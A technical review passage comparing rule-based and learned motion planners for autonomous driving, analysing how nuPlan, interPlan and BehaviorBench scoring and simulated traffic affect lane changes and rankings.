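Dauner's breakdown by scenario type suggests that PDM-Hybrid loses very little by never changing lanes. Val14 contains 70 scenarios in which the human driver was starting to change lanes. PDM-Hybrid scores 93 on them with non-reactive traffic and 95 with reactive traffic, no worse than its overall average. It scores lower on turns, at 87 to 89. Even a perfect result in all 70 lane-change scenarios would raise its Val14 score by less than half a point. Lane changes could also help in other scenarios, such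 as near a hotel entrance where cars are stopping, but the potential gain there is also small because the planner already averages 93.

The plain lane follower scored only about 60 in the lane-change scenarios that nuPlan's makers tested, more than 30 points below these figures. Neither planner can change lanes, so most of the gap between them must have other causes, such as the choice of path or poor tracking by the controller. The two tests used different scenarios, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

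### Did it drive better than a human?

In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed beats the replayed human drive by 92 to 80, but the comparison is misleading because the replay planner follows the human's recorded path whatever happens around it. The other vehicles don't repeat the recording, so that path can lead to a collision. For example, a car ahead may pull away from a traffic light more slowly than it did in the recording. A real driver would wait, but the replayed car drives into the back of it and nuPlan counts an at-fault collision. The score of 80 therefore partly measures how far the simulated traffic departs from the recording, and is weak evidence of how well people drive.

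The replayed human's non-reactive score of 94 is a fairer comparison, but still an imperfect one. Dauner and colleagues say that the controller occasionally drifts off the human's path, which may explain why careful human drivers sometimes appear to leave the road. PDM-Closed avoids much of this drift because it simulates the controller in advance. The humans also lose points for speeding. PDM-Closed's score of 93 therefore shows that it satisfies nuPlan's scoring rules about as well as a replayed human does. It breaks fewer traffic rules but makes less progress and drives less comfortably.

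### Why the team left out lane changes

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their planner never changes lanes. They explain that attempts to do so often ended in collisions while the car was between two lanes, and that nuPlan's metrics penalise such collisions heavily. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

Dauner's thesis adds a second reason, which is that the scenarios are short. They have to be, because the recording contains only the surroundings of the human-driven car, and the simulation works only while the ego vehicle stays reasonably close to where that car was. As a result, the planner is only "marginally penalized" for staying in its lane. A car in the wrong lane would eventually miss its turn, but it often won't reach the turn within 15 seconds.

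PDM-Closed's method does not rule out lane changes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) extends it with proposals for every lane along the route and chooses among them with the same scoring function. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes a simpler modification, with lateral offsets of up to four metres instead of one. The successor by Ghosh and colleagues also searches for new paths at every step. They modified the copied nuPlan score, adding a term that rewards getting closer to the destination and reducing the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic when the way ahead is blocked. Such changes matter on tests that require these manoeuvres. PDM-Closed scores 92 on Val14 but 42 on interPlan, the benchmark introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024).

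### Exploit or ordinary engineering?

A sceptic could say that PDM-Closed won by exploiting the benchmark. It contains a near copy of nuPlan's metrics and an exact copy of its controller, so it can estimate its own score before it moves. Its emergency brake also suits the scoring rules, because nuPlan never counts a collision as the car's fault if the car is stationary. Dauner explains that the brake ensures this when, for instance, a replayed vehicle runs into the car.

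But most of this is normal in model predictive control. Any such planner needs an explicit objective and a model of its vehicle, and engineers building one for a real car would also measure how that car responds to steering and braking. Collisions, road edges, progress and comfort belong in almost any driving objective. The two terms that matter most in Dauner's tests, progress and staying on the road, are also the least specific to nuPlan. Removing any one of the others lowers the score by at most two points, although this may understate their joint effect, since the collision and TTC terms cover many of the same dangers. The team did not test a sensible objective designed without reference to nuPlan's metrics, so it is unknown how many points the planner gained from the close match.

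Detecting the test mode is the clearest exploit, but it did not affect how the car drove. The emergency brake adds one or two points, and braking before a likely crash is also right on a real road. Neither explains the planner's 15-point lead over plain IDM.

The benchmark's incentives did, however, lead the team to leave out lane changes. The team tried them, found that they led to heavily penalised crashes, and had almost nothing to gain from making them safe. Leaving them out was a reasonable decision for an entrant, and the team disclosed it. But the best closed-loop planner in the challenge still lacked a basic driving skill, and its score of 93 barely reflected this.

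## What happens when the test requires a lane change?

PDM-Closed averages 92 on Val14, but it does badly in a few scenarios, and these are a natural place to look for lane changes it should have made. Marcel Hallgarten, one of PDM-Closed's developers, searched them with four colleagues for *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, the paper that introduced interPlan. They found 51 scenarios in which the planner scored below 60 and sorted them by cause:

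| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle starts off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appears in front of the ego vehicle | 7 |
| Simulated drivers behave dangerously, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line or clipping the road edge in a tight turn | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6 |
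| Collision while merging | 4 |

In 28 of the 51 scenarios, the simulation or the simulated drivers caused the problem. They also contributed to the ten collisions with pedestrians and merging vehicles, because nuPlan's pedestrians cannot react and its IDM drivers ignore vehicles in the next lane even when the lanes are about to merge. That leaves 13 scenarios, about 1% of Val14, in which the planner was clearly at fault.

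Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, report something similar for a planner that combines PDM-Closed with a version of the learned planner FlowDrive. They inspected all 16 of its remaining at-fault collisions on Val14 and judged ten of them unavoidable for any planner.

None of the 51 scenarios involved negotiating a lane change with other traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues therefore widened the search to every scenario labelled as a lane change in which PDM-Closed scored below 90. In all of these, PDM-Closed either got stuck in a pick-up and drop-off zone or lost points for slow or uncomfortable driving. The human driver had changed lanes, but the route did not require it.

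This explains why PDM-Closed does so well in Val14's lane-change scenarios. When Le Large and colleagues ran the planners with the same emergency brake in reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 94 in these 70 scenarios, FlowDrive 91 and the combination of the two 93. The gaps are small, but PDM-Closed could not have come first if the label "changing lane" required the planner to change lanes.

### The interPlan benchmark

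Hallgarten's team altered existing nuPlan scenarios because recordings rarely contain the scenes the team wanted, and staging an accident or a child running into the road would be dangerous. They added parked cars, traffic cones, crashed vehicles, pedestrians and extra traffic, or moved the destination. interPlan has 80 of these scenarios, ten of each of eight types, all with reactive traffic.

In the 30 lane-change scenarios, the planner can reach its destination only from another lane, and in one scenario it has to cross three lanes. The team placed vehicles at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart for light, medium and dense traffic. Some drivers follow nuPlan's usual IDM and brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive drivers brake only once it is completely in the lane. The jaywalkers are fairer than nuPlan's ordinary pedestrians because they start to cross when the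 ego vehicle approaches and always leave it time to react.

nuPlan's score would hardly have registered a missed lane change, so the team changed the score as well. They added a term to the weighted mean for the share of the required lane changes that the planner completes. They also added a gate that sets the score to zero if the ego vehicle gets stuck in front of an obstacle. In the overtaking and accident scenarios, where the only way past is through the oncoming lane, they switched off the driving-direction gate. Under nuPlan's original rules, a planner could score more by waiting behind a double-parked van than by driving around it. On interPlan, waiting scores zero and driving around the van costs nothing.

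These are the results of three rule-based planners. MOBIL is a rule for changing lanes, added here to the plain IDM planner.

| Scenario type | What the planner has to do | IDM | IDM with MOBIL | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | Get past cones that block the lane | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| Accident site | Drive around crashed vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaywalkers | Stop for pedestrians | 66 | 66 | 48 |
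| Nudging | Move over slightly to pass a parked vehicle | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Overtaking | Pass a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lane change, light traffic | Reach another lane | 61 | 71 | 62 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | Reach another lane | 61 | 21 | 62 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | Reach another lane | 61 | 70 | 62 |
| All 80 | | 31 | 31 | 42 |

PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42 but was still the best of the eight existing planners the team tested. The five learned planners scored between 4 and 25. The team had trained them only on ordinary nuPlan recordings, so these scenes were outside their training data. The design of most of these planners doesn't restrict them to one lane, but they often crashed or left the road. UrbanDriver, for example, stayed on the road in only 30% of the lane-change scenarios.

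PDM-Closed does well at nudging because it can drive a metre to either side of the centerline. In the overtaking scenarios, the same offsets got it past one of the ten parked vehicles, the one with no oncoming traffic. At accident sites it stops and does not drive around the wrecks. With jaywalkers it does worse than plain IDM, which Hallgarten and colleagues attribute to its short look-ahead. In one scenario it swerved around the pedestrians at speed instead of stopping for them.

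In the lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed never collides or leaves the road, but it also never reaches the goal lane. It still scores 62 in each of the three traffic densities. These 30 scenarios therefore supply more than half of its interPlan total, although they were designed to test lane changes. If missing the goal lane scored zero, its total would be 19.

### Why staying in lane still pays

MOBIL uses a car-following formula, such as IDM, to estimate how a lane change would alter the acceleration of the drivers it affects. The change is allowed if the driver behind in the new lane would not have to brake too hard and the overall gain is large enough. Hallgarten's team used a simple version of MOBIL. When it allows a change, the planner gives the controller a series of points to follow in the next lane.

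This planner completed 52% of the lane changes, the highest rate of any planner in the initial comparison. (52% of 30 scenarios is 15.6, so the figure probably includes partial credit for unfinished lane changes.) But it crashed in a fifth of the scenarios and left the road in 7%. Its average score over the 30 scenarios is 54, eight points below that of PDM-Closed, which never attempted a lane change. Some crashes happened because the controller could not settle the car into the new lane without swinging from side to side. Others happened because MOBIL predicted that a car approaching from behind would brake, and an assertive driver did not.

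The team does not state the weight of the lane-change term, but the results put a limit on it. If the weight is $w$, added to nuPlan's existing 16, a car that completes no lane change and gets full marks for everything else scores

$$\frac{16}{16 + w}.$$

PDM-Closed's score of 0.62 gives a $w$ of about 10. If the planner also lost points elsewhere, $w$ is smaller. Completing the lane changes can therefore add at most 38 points out of 100, while a crash on the way loses the 62 points that the planner would have got by staying where it was. Suppose that a planner completes a share $g$ of its lane changes and crashes or leaves the road in a share $f$ of its scenarios. Compared with PDM-Closed, it gains roughly

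$$38g - 62f$$

points, so it needs more than 1.6 successes for every failure to come out ahead.

Hallgarten's team also built planners that allow a test of this estimate. Once a second, a language model chooses whether to follow the lane, merge left or right, overtake an obstacle or wait. PDM-Closed then works out how to drive the chosen manoeuvre. The three versions differ only in the language model:

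| Planner | Lane changes completed | Scenarios without a collision | Average lane-change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 0% | 100% | 62 |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | 43% | 87% | 70 |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-13B | 43% | 83% | 63 |
| PDM-Closed with GPT-3.5 | 47% | 77% | 60 |
| IDM with MOBIL | 52% | 80% | 54 |

The estimate correctly predicts a gain of eight points for the Llama-7B version. For MOBIL, it predicts a gain of about three points, but the score fell by eight. Part of this difference may come from cars that reached the goal lane and then crashed, because the gate cancels their credit for the lane change. Close calls and uncomfortable steering would account for more of it.

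MOBIL's losses also come almost entirely from medium traffic. In light and dense traffic it beats PDM-Closed by eight or nine points. All three language-model versions do worst in medium traffic too, so the ten medium-traffic scenarios may just be harder. With so few scenarios, a single crash moves the average for a traffic density by six points or more.

interPlan's score therefore favours staying in lane only for planners that are bad at changing lanes. A planner that always completed the manoeuvre, apart from the occasional crash, would gain by trying it at any crash risk up to about 38%. In nuPlan's original score, the limit was 3% if staying in lane lost a tenth of the human's distance. The new term makes the score much less timid, but also far more lenient about crashes. The Llama-13B version crashes in one scenario out of six and completes fewer than half of its lane changes, and it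 scores about the same as a planner that never crashes and never arrives. No passenger would want either of them.

### Giving PDM-Closed more lanes

The language-model versions show that PDM-Closed's method can handle lane changes if something else suggests them. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* does this without a language model. Its planner, SPDM, keeps PDM-Closed's usual 15 proposals and adds others for every lane along the route. Each added proposal has a smooth speed curve that starts at the car's current speed and acceleration and levels off at a target speed. As a check, the researchers also gave PDM-Closed 60 proposals, all in the same lane.

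| Planner | Proposals | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 15 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 41.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 60 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 43.0 |
| SPDM | 20 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 49.7 |
| SPDM | 30 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 59.1 |
| SPDM | 60 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 63.7 |

Adding proposals in the same lane barely improves the interPlan score, while adding proposals in other lanes raises it by 22 points. SPDM uses PDM-Closed's internal score, which has no term for lane changes. This suggests that PDM-Closed stayed in its lane because it had no proposals in other lanes, not because of how it scored them.

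On Val14, the extra proposals lower the score by a point. Lane changes don't explain the drop, since 60 proposals in a single lane lower the score just as much. But a team that used Val14 to choose the number of proposals would stop at 15, which would remove the planner's ability to change lanes. With 15 proposals, SPDM scores 42 on interPlan, the same as PDM-Closed.

Ghosh and colleagues have the highest interPlan scores so far. Their rule-based successor to PDM-Closed scores 72 alone and 74 when combined with a driving model built on a small language model. That driving model scores only 40 by itself, so the rules contribute most of the combined score. They conclude that many scenarios researchers call hard only require a planner that can change lanes and update its route.

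The same abilities raise scores less on recorded traffic. Test14-hard, another selection from nuPlan, consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed did especially badly. In reactive traffic, the rule-based successor scores 81 on it and PDM-Closed scores 75. The gap is five points (before rounding), compared with 30 on interPlan. If Test14-hard resembles the 51 scenarios from Val14, many of its low scores come from simulation faults that changing lanes cannot fix.

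A planner can score a higher interPlan total without being better at changing lanes. The combined planner by Le Large and colleagues scores 54, against 43 for PDM-Closed with the same emergency brake. But in the three lane-change types it scores between 62 and 65, almost the same as PDM-Closed. Nearly all of its gain comes from jaywalkers (86 instead of 54), accident sites (30 instead of 0) and overtaking (27 instead of 9). FlowDrive alone beats PDM-Closed in light traffic, by 68 to 62, but scores only about 40 in medium and dense traffic.

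Two versions of interPlan are in use, so comparisons between papers also need care. The benchmark's code repository, *interPlan* (mh0797, 2024), contains 335 scenarios, 80 of which form the official test. The scores cited so far all come from those 80. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling*, tested their learned Flow Planner on all 335, so its score of 62 is not directly comparable with SPDM's 64.

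The full set is much easier. Diffusion Planner, another learned planner, scores 53 on it in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, but about 25 on the official 80. Tan and colleagues give no result for PDM-Closed, but Wizwand's *Motion Planning on interPlan (interPlan Metric)*, a web page that collects published results, lists it at 70. The page also lists the learned planner PlanTF at 47.7, the same score as in Tan's comparison, so its figures are probably for the full set too. If so, Flow Planner is about eight points behind PDM-Closed, although a comparison with PDM-Closed's usual score of 42 would suggest it is 20 points ahead.

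### No points without reaching the goal

BehaviorBench, a benchmark that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in 2026, goes further than interPlan and gives no credit at all to a planner that fails to arrive. It uses recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of American traffic data, and a much faster simulator than nuPlan's. Its score for a scenario is

$$G\,(1 - A)(1 - O)\,(0.5\,L + 0.3\,M + 0.2\,K).$$

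$G$ is 1 if the ego vehicle gets within two metres of a goal point at a low enough speed, and 0 otherwise. $A$ is 1 if it causes a collision, and $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road. The remaining terms measure how well the car lines up with its lane ($L$), how close it stays to the middle ($M$) and how comfortably it drives ($K$). Lane keeping thus makes up 80% of the points, but a car scores only if it reaches the goal. City lanes are usually more than three metres wide, so a car that ends up level with the goal but in the wrong lane is too far away and scores zero.

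The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenarios. The researchers sampled the first set at random and filled the second with the 1,000 recordings that ranked highest for interaction. The number of road users whose paths crossed that of the ego vehicle counted for 30% of the ranking, and time spent less than three seconds from a collision for 20%. Changes of speed and steering near other road users counted for 15% each, and the number of vehicles nearby and the distance to the goal for 10% each.

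They then halved the result if the ego vehicle could reach its goal without changing lanes or turning. A busy scene on a straight road with a raw value of 0.7 drops to 0.35 and ranks below a quieter scene with a turn and a value of 0.4. The halving favours scenes that require a lane change, which PDM-Closed cannot solve, but it also favours scenes with turns, which PDM-Closed can make. The researchers don't report how many of the 1,000 scenes require a lane change.

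With IDM traffic, the results are:

| Planner | Interactive set | Random set |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 24 | 64 |
| PPO (learned) | 45 | 58 |
| PDM-Closed with PPO | 57 | 69 |

PPO is a neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in simulations where copies of it controlled all the vehicles. Its reward depended only on whether it reached the goal, avoided collisions and stayed on the road.

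PDM-Closed loses its points by failing to reach the goal. On the interactive set, it causes a collision in 1.7% of scenarios and leaves the road in 0.7%, but it reaches the goal in only 25%. Missed lane changes can't be the whole reason, because it also fails to reach the goal in a third of the random scenarios. A planner may also fail because it drives too slowly or waits too long for others to move. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, which also makes its traffic less like nuPlan's.

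The strict goal rule removes any reward for waiting in the wrong lane, so a planner there has no scoring reason to avoid a risky lane change. If the goal is in the next lane, staying put and crashing both score zero, so a lane change with a 90% risk of a crash has a higher expected score than staying put. The break-even crash risk, above which staying put would score better, is at most 38% on interPlan but close to 100% under the strict rule. PPO scores higher than PDM-Closed on the interactive set, although it causes more than twice as many collisions.

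The best planner in the table, a hybrid of PDM-Closed and PPO, avoids this trade-off. PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its proposals scores above zero. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, PPO takes over. The hybrid then simulates PPO's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best score. In the training run that the researchers describe in detail, the hybrid reached the goal in 77% of the interactive scenarios and caused a collision in only 0.8%. It caused fewer collisions than PDM-Closed and reached the goal far more often.

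The hybrid gains very little on nuPlan's own scenes. It scores 43.2 on interPlan, compared with 41.7 for PDM-Closed in the same test, and 92.5 on Val14, compared with 92.1. nuPlan's simulator is too slow to try several actions, so the hybrid used only PPO's single most likely one, which may have weakened the planner. The rule for handing over control probably matters too. A car that drives smoothly along the wrong lane has a good proposal at every step, so PDM-Closed keeps control and the car never changes lanes.

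## Is the scoring rule to blame, or the traffic and the rival planners?

nuPlan's score makes waiting cheap, and PDM-Closed waits. It is tempting to conclude that rule-based planners led the benchmark because the score suited them. But they would also have led if the learned planners simply drove badly, or if the simulated traffic was easier for a rule-based planner to handle. These explanations can be told apart. A lead that comes from the score's caution should shrink when progress counts for more. A lead over weak rivals should vanish once someone trains a better one, and a lead that comes from the traffic should change with the traffic model.

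### Predicting a driver is not driving

Dauner and colleagues built a deliberately simple network, PDM-Open, which predicts the human driver's positions over the next eight seconds. They varied what the network could see. They also ran the IDM lane follower with its maximum acceleration cut to a tenth. The results on Val14 were:

| Planner | Open-loop | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM lane follower | 38 | 76 | 77 |
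| IDM with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 66 | 54 |
| PDM-Open, seeing only the car's current motion | 69 | 50 | 51 |
| PDM-Open, also seeing the last two seconds | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| PDM-Open, seeing current motion and the centerline | 85 | 53 | 54 |
| PDM-Open, seeing all three | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The last version had the highest open-loop score of any planner the team tested, although it receives no information about other road users and so cannot brake for a pedestrian. It presumably predicts well because drivers mostly follow their lane at a steady speed.

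In closed loop this is not enough. Dauner and colleagues describe a scene in which the lane follower picks a different lane from the human, while PDM-Open correctly predicts the human's lane. After half a second of simulation, PDM-Open is extrapolating its own small errors, and the car eventually veers off the road. The lane follower gets a low open-loop score because its lane differs from the human's, but a high closed-loop score because it stays on the road.

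Giving the network the car's recent motion as input makes this worse. Without a centerline, it raises the open-loop score by three points but lowers the closed-loop score with replayed traffic by 16. One likely reason is that the network learns to copy the driver's previous action, a shortcut that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* lists among the known faults of learned planners. The previous action was a good one in the recording, but in simulation it may be the planner's own mistake. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed loop that Dauner and colleagues tested, receives no information about the car's own motion, and they suggest this may be why it did well.

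Cutting the lane follower's acceleration lowered its closed-loop score by 10 points with replayed traffic and by 23 with IDM traffic. If the score simply rewarded slow driving, this change should have raised it, or at least done little harm.

Imitation learning also transferred poorly between cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in closed loop with replayed traffic. It scored 57 in Las Vegas, 49 in Boston, 39 in Pittsburgh and 23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

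### Where the learned planners lose their points

Jaeger and colleagues reran many planners on Val14 and published the sub-scores, which make it possible to check whether the learned ones lost points for boldness or for bad driving. Their own planner, CaRL, learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. These are the results with non-reactive traffic:

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Ego progress | CLS-NR | Gates and progress only (estimate) |
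|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (imitation) | 69 | 79 | 92 | 50 | 48 |
| IDM lane follower (rules) | 89 | 94 | 85 | 76 | 70 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 94 | 96 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 88 |
| CaRL, standard version (reinforcement) | 97 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 98 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 90 |

UrbanDriver makes nearly as much progress as PDM-Closed, but any sensible scoring rule would rank it last because it causes a collision in at least 31% of scenarios and leaves the road in 21%.

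The final column gives a rough estimate of each planner's score if progress were the only term in the weighted mean, without time to collision, speeding or comfort. It multiplies each planner's average progress by its averages on the collision, drivable-area and driving-direction gates. The estimate is too low for planners that fail often, because one scenario can fail several gates at once. Even so, the lane follower stays far ahead of UrbanDriver, and PDM-Closed stays ahead of PlanTF. Diffusion Planner nearly matches PDM-Closed, and CaRL matches it. The cautious terms in nuPlan's score therefore add two or three points to PDM-Closed's results relative to its best learned rivals, but they don't explain its lead over the others.

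### What the scenario types show

nuPlan's breakdown by scenario type gives another check. If cheap waiting explained the lane follower's lead over UrbanDriver, that lead should be largest where the human driver waited or followed. In the three waiting scenarios quoted earlier (behind a long vehicle, stationary in traffic and stopping behind another vehicle), it is only zero to four points with replayed traffic. In the lane-change scenarios UrbanDriver is well ahead. The lane follower gets its lead in other places:

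| Scenario type (non-reactive / reactive) | Lane follower | UrbanDriver |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sideways acceleration | 84 / 85 | 58 / 54 |
| Starting a right turn | 33 / 40 | 14 / 12 |
| Crossing a pick-up and drop-off area | 68 / 71 | 49 / 48 |
| Starting a left turn | 56 / 63 | 48 / 51 |
| Driving fast | 77 / 89 | 89 / 90 |
| Near many moving vehicles | 82 / 84 | 89 / 80 |

Its largest leads are in scenes with a lot of steering, where small errors most easily take a car off the road. This explanation is an inference, because Karnchanachari and colleagues don't split these results by sub-score, but it fits UrbanDriver's poor drivable-area result. UrbanDriver leads in three of the 14 types with replayed traffic and in two with IDM traffic.

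Here nuPlan scored a planner 15 to 20 points higher than a lane follower for handling lane-change scenes better, which counts against the simple claim that its score cannot reward this. But PDM-Closed scores well over 90 in such scenes without changing lanes, so a better lane follower can recover most of those points.

### Simulated drivers that suit some planners

Karnchanachari and colleagues raise the traffic explanation themselves. The reactive vehicles use much the same formula as the IDM planner, and they say this may give it "an unfair advantage". A planner with such an advantage should do better in IDM traffic than among replayed vehicles. On Val14, the lane follower gains less than two points from the switch, and PDM-Closed loses slightly. What changes a great deal is the performance of the imitators, as the sub-scores of Jaeger and colleagues show:

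| Planner | Ego progress, replayed traffic | Ego progress, IDM traffic | Change in closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM lane follower | 85 | 85 | +1.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 90 | −0.7 |
| CaRL, standard version | 94 | 91 | −0.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 94 | 86 | −6.9 |
| PlanTF | 91 | 77 | −8.5 |
| PLUTO without its rule-based step | 89 | 75 | −10.8 |

PLUTO is an imitation planner that normally uses PDM-Closed's simulation and scoring to choose among its own proposals. Without that step, PLUTO causes slightly fewer collisions in IDM traffic than in replayed traffic, as does PlanTF. Both learned planners lose points in IDM traffic because they make too little progress, so here the score penalises their excessive caution. PlanTF fails the progress gate in about 1% of scenarios with replayed traffic and in 10% with IDM traffic.

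Jaeger and colleagues observe that IDM vehicles regularly block the road in the reactive simulation. They attribute the imitators' losses to unfamiliar traffic, since the recordings the imitators learned from contain no such drivers. Results from their own planner, CaRL, support this explanation. It trained with replayed traffic half the time and IDM traffic the other half, and it loses less than a point. So the advantage seems to belong to any planner that accounts for how IDM vehicles behave, whether through hand-written rules or training.

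Replayed traffic is biased too. Dauner and colleagues call it excessively aggressive, and they call IDM traffic unrealistically passive. Replay also favours a planner that stays close to the human driver's path, because the recorded traffic left gaps where the human drove.

### Replacing the traffic

Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles with learned ones and kept nuPlan's closed-loop score. If the rule-based planners had led only because of the score, they should still have led in the new traffic.

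The traffic model, nuPlan-R, is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible movements remain. Each vehicle's state at each moment has its own noise level, low for known past positions and high for future ones. When the ego vehicle does something unexpected, the simulator can therefore insert its new position and let the network adjust the rest. The vehicles update ten times a second.

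Only some of them react. The simulator ranks every vehicle $i$ by how much it matters to the ego vehicle,

$$\mathcal{I}_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_{\text{thresh}}} + w_v \frac{|v_{i,\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,(1 - |\cos \Delta\theta_i|),$$

where $d_i$ is its distance, $d_{\text{thresh}}$ sets how quickly relevance fades with distance, $v_{i,\text{rel}}$ is its speed relative to the ego vehicle, $\Delta\theta_i$ is the difference in heading, and the three $w$ are weights. A nearby car crossing at a right angle ranks high. The highest-ranked vehicles follow the network and the others replay their recordings. The selection saves computing time and keeps the scene from drifting away from realistic traffic.

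Peng and colleagues compared the resulting traffic with the recordings in eight-second simulations. Its distribution of times to collision differed from that of real traffic about a quarter as much as IDM traffic's did. The new vehicles leave the mapped road area in 4.8% of cases, close to the 4.4% in the recordings, whereas IDM vehicles never leave it. They also hit the ego vehicle less often than IDM vehicles do (1.5% against 2.3%), partly because they can move aside instead of only braking.

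The team then tested eight planners on two further selections from nuPlan's 14 challenge types, Test14-random and Test14-hard:

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
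| IDM lane follower | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| RasterModel | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Replayed human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

All three rule-based planners lose points, and four of the five learned ones gain, the exception being RasterModel, an older image-based network. On Test14-random, no planner changes rank, but PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner rises from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second.

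Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefited from simplistic traffic and that their own benchmark is fairer. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is less certain, because learned traffic may favour learned planners just as IDM traffic favours planners built for it. The replayed human drive scores 17 to 18 points higher in the learned traffic, so that traffic must stay fairly close to the recording, which helps any planner that imitates the human. On Test14-hard, scores in learned traffic are also close to those in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed scores 65 with replayed traffic and 67 with learned traffic, and Diffusion Planner scores 76 with both. This may be because both kinds of traffic resemble real driving, or because so many vehicles in nuPlan-R still replay their recordings that the two tests are nearly the same.

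### A test set made from one planner's failures

The change in the top ranking on Test14-hard may have another cause. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* points out that the set was built from scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed. If a test's scenarios are chosen by where one planner failed, that planner will do badly on the test even if it drives no worse than the others, because some of its failures were due to chance and the others did not share them.

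Comparing scores on Test14-hard and Val14 gives an estimate of this handicap. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 28 points lower on Test14-hard than on Val14. The five other planners for which the paper gives both scores drop by 13 to 16 points, so the scenarios are harder, but PDM-Closed loses about 12 points more than any of them. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed drops by 17 points and the others by 11 to 14.

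The handicap is therefore much larger in replayed traffic, and scores in nuPlan-R's traffic are close to those in replay. So the way the scenarios were chosen may explain some of PDM-Closed's fall from the first group to fourth place on Test14-hard. Test14-random is better for judging the effect of traffic, and the order of the planners did not change there.

### The standings in late 2026

Rule-based planners no longer lead Val14. These are published scores from the three most recent comparisons, with a dash where they give none:

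| Planner | Kind | Val14, CLS-NR | Val14, CLS-R | Test14-hard, CLS-NR | Test14-hard, CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | – |
| FlowDrive with rule-based selection | learned and rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | learned and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | learned | 93.9 | 93.1 | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – | – |
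| PLUTO | learned and rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| CaRL, standard version | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | – | – |
| Textbook lattice planner | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

*CarPlanner* (2025) presents another planner trained by reinforcement learning, but its results don't belong in this table because they come from a reduced Val14 with 318 scenarios.

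Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, combines PDM-Closed and FlowDrive. At each step it compares one proposal from each planner. PDM-Closed's proposal scores higher in 29% of steps and FlowDrive's in 19%, and the two tie in the rest. Mosaic, the planner at the top of the table, therefore still relies on lane following for a good part of its driving.

CaRL appears twice because it has two versions. Papers can disagree about whether it beats PDM-Closed because they may test different ones. The standard version, whose reward is mainly distance covered, scores a point or two below PDM-Closed. The version that beats PDM-Closed trained for twice as long, with a reward rewritten to match nuPlan's scoring weights.

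GIGAFLOW trained entirely in simulation, without nuPlan recordings and with copies of itself as the other drivers. Jaeger and colleagues put its training at a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as tuned CaRL needed. The network can drive in many styles, which its developers select through settings after training. GIGAFLOW and CaRL both learned by driving, so they practised recovering from their own mistakes, which planners trained by imitation never do. Both matched or beat PDM-Closed under the same scoring rule and in the same IDM traffic, which is the clearest evidence that the early learned planners trailed because of how they were trained.

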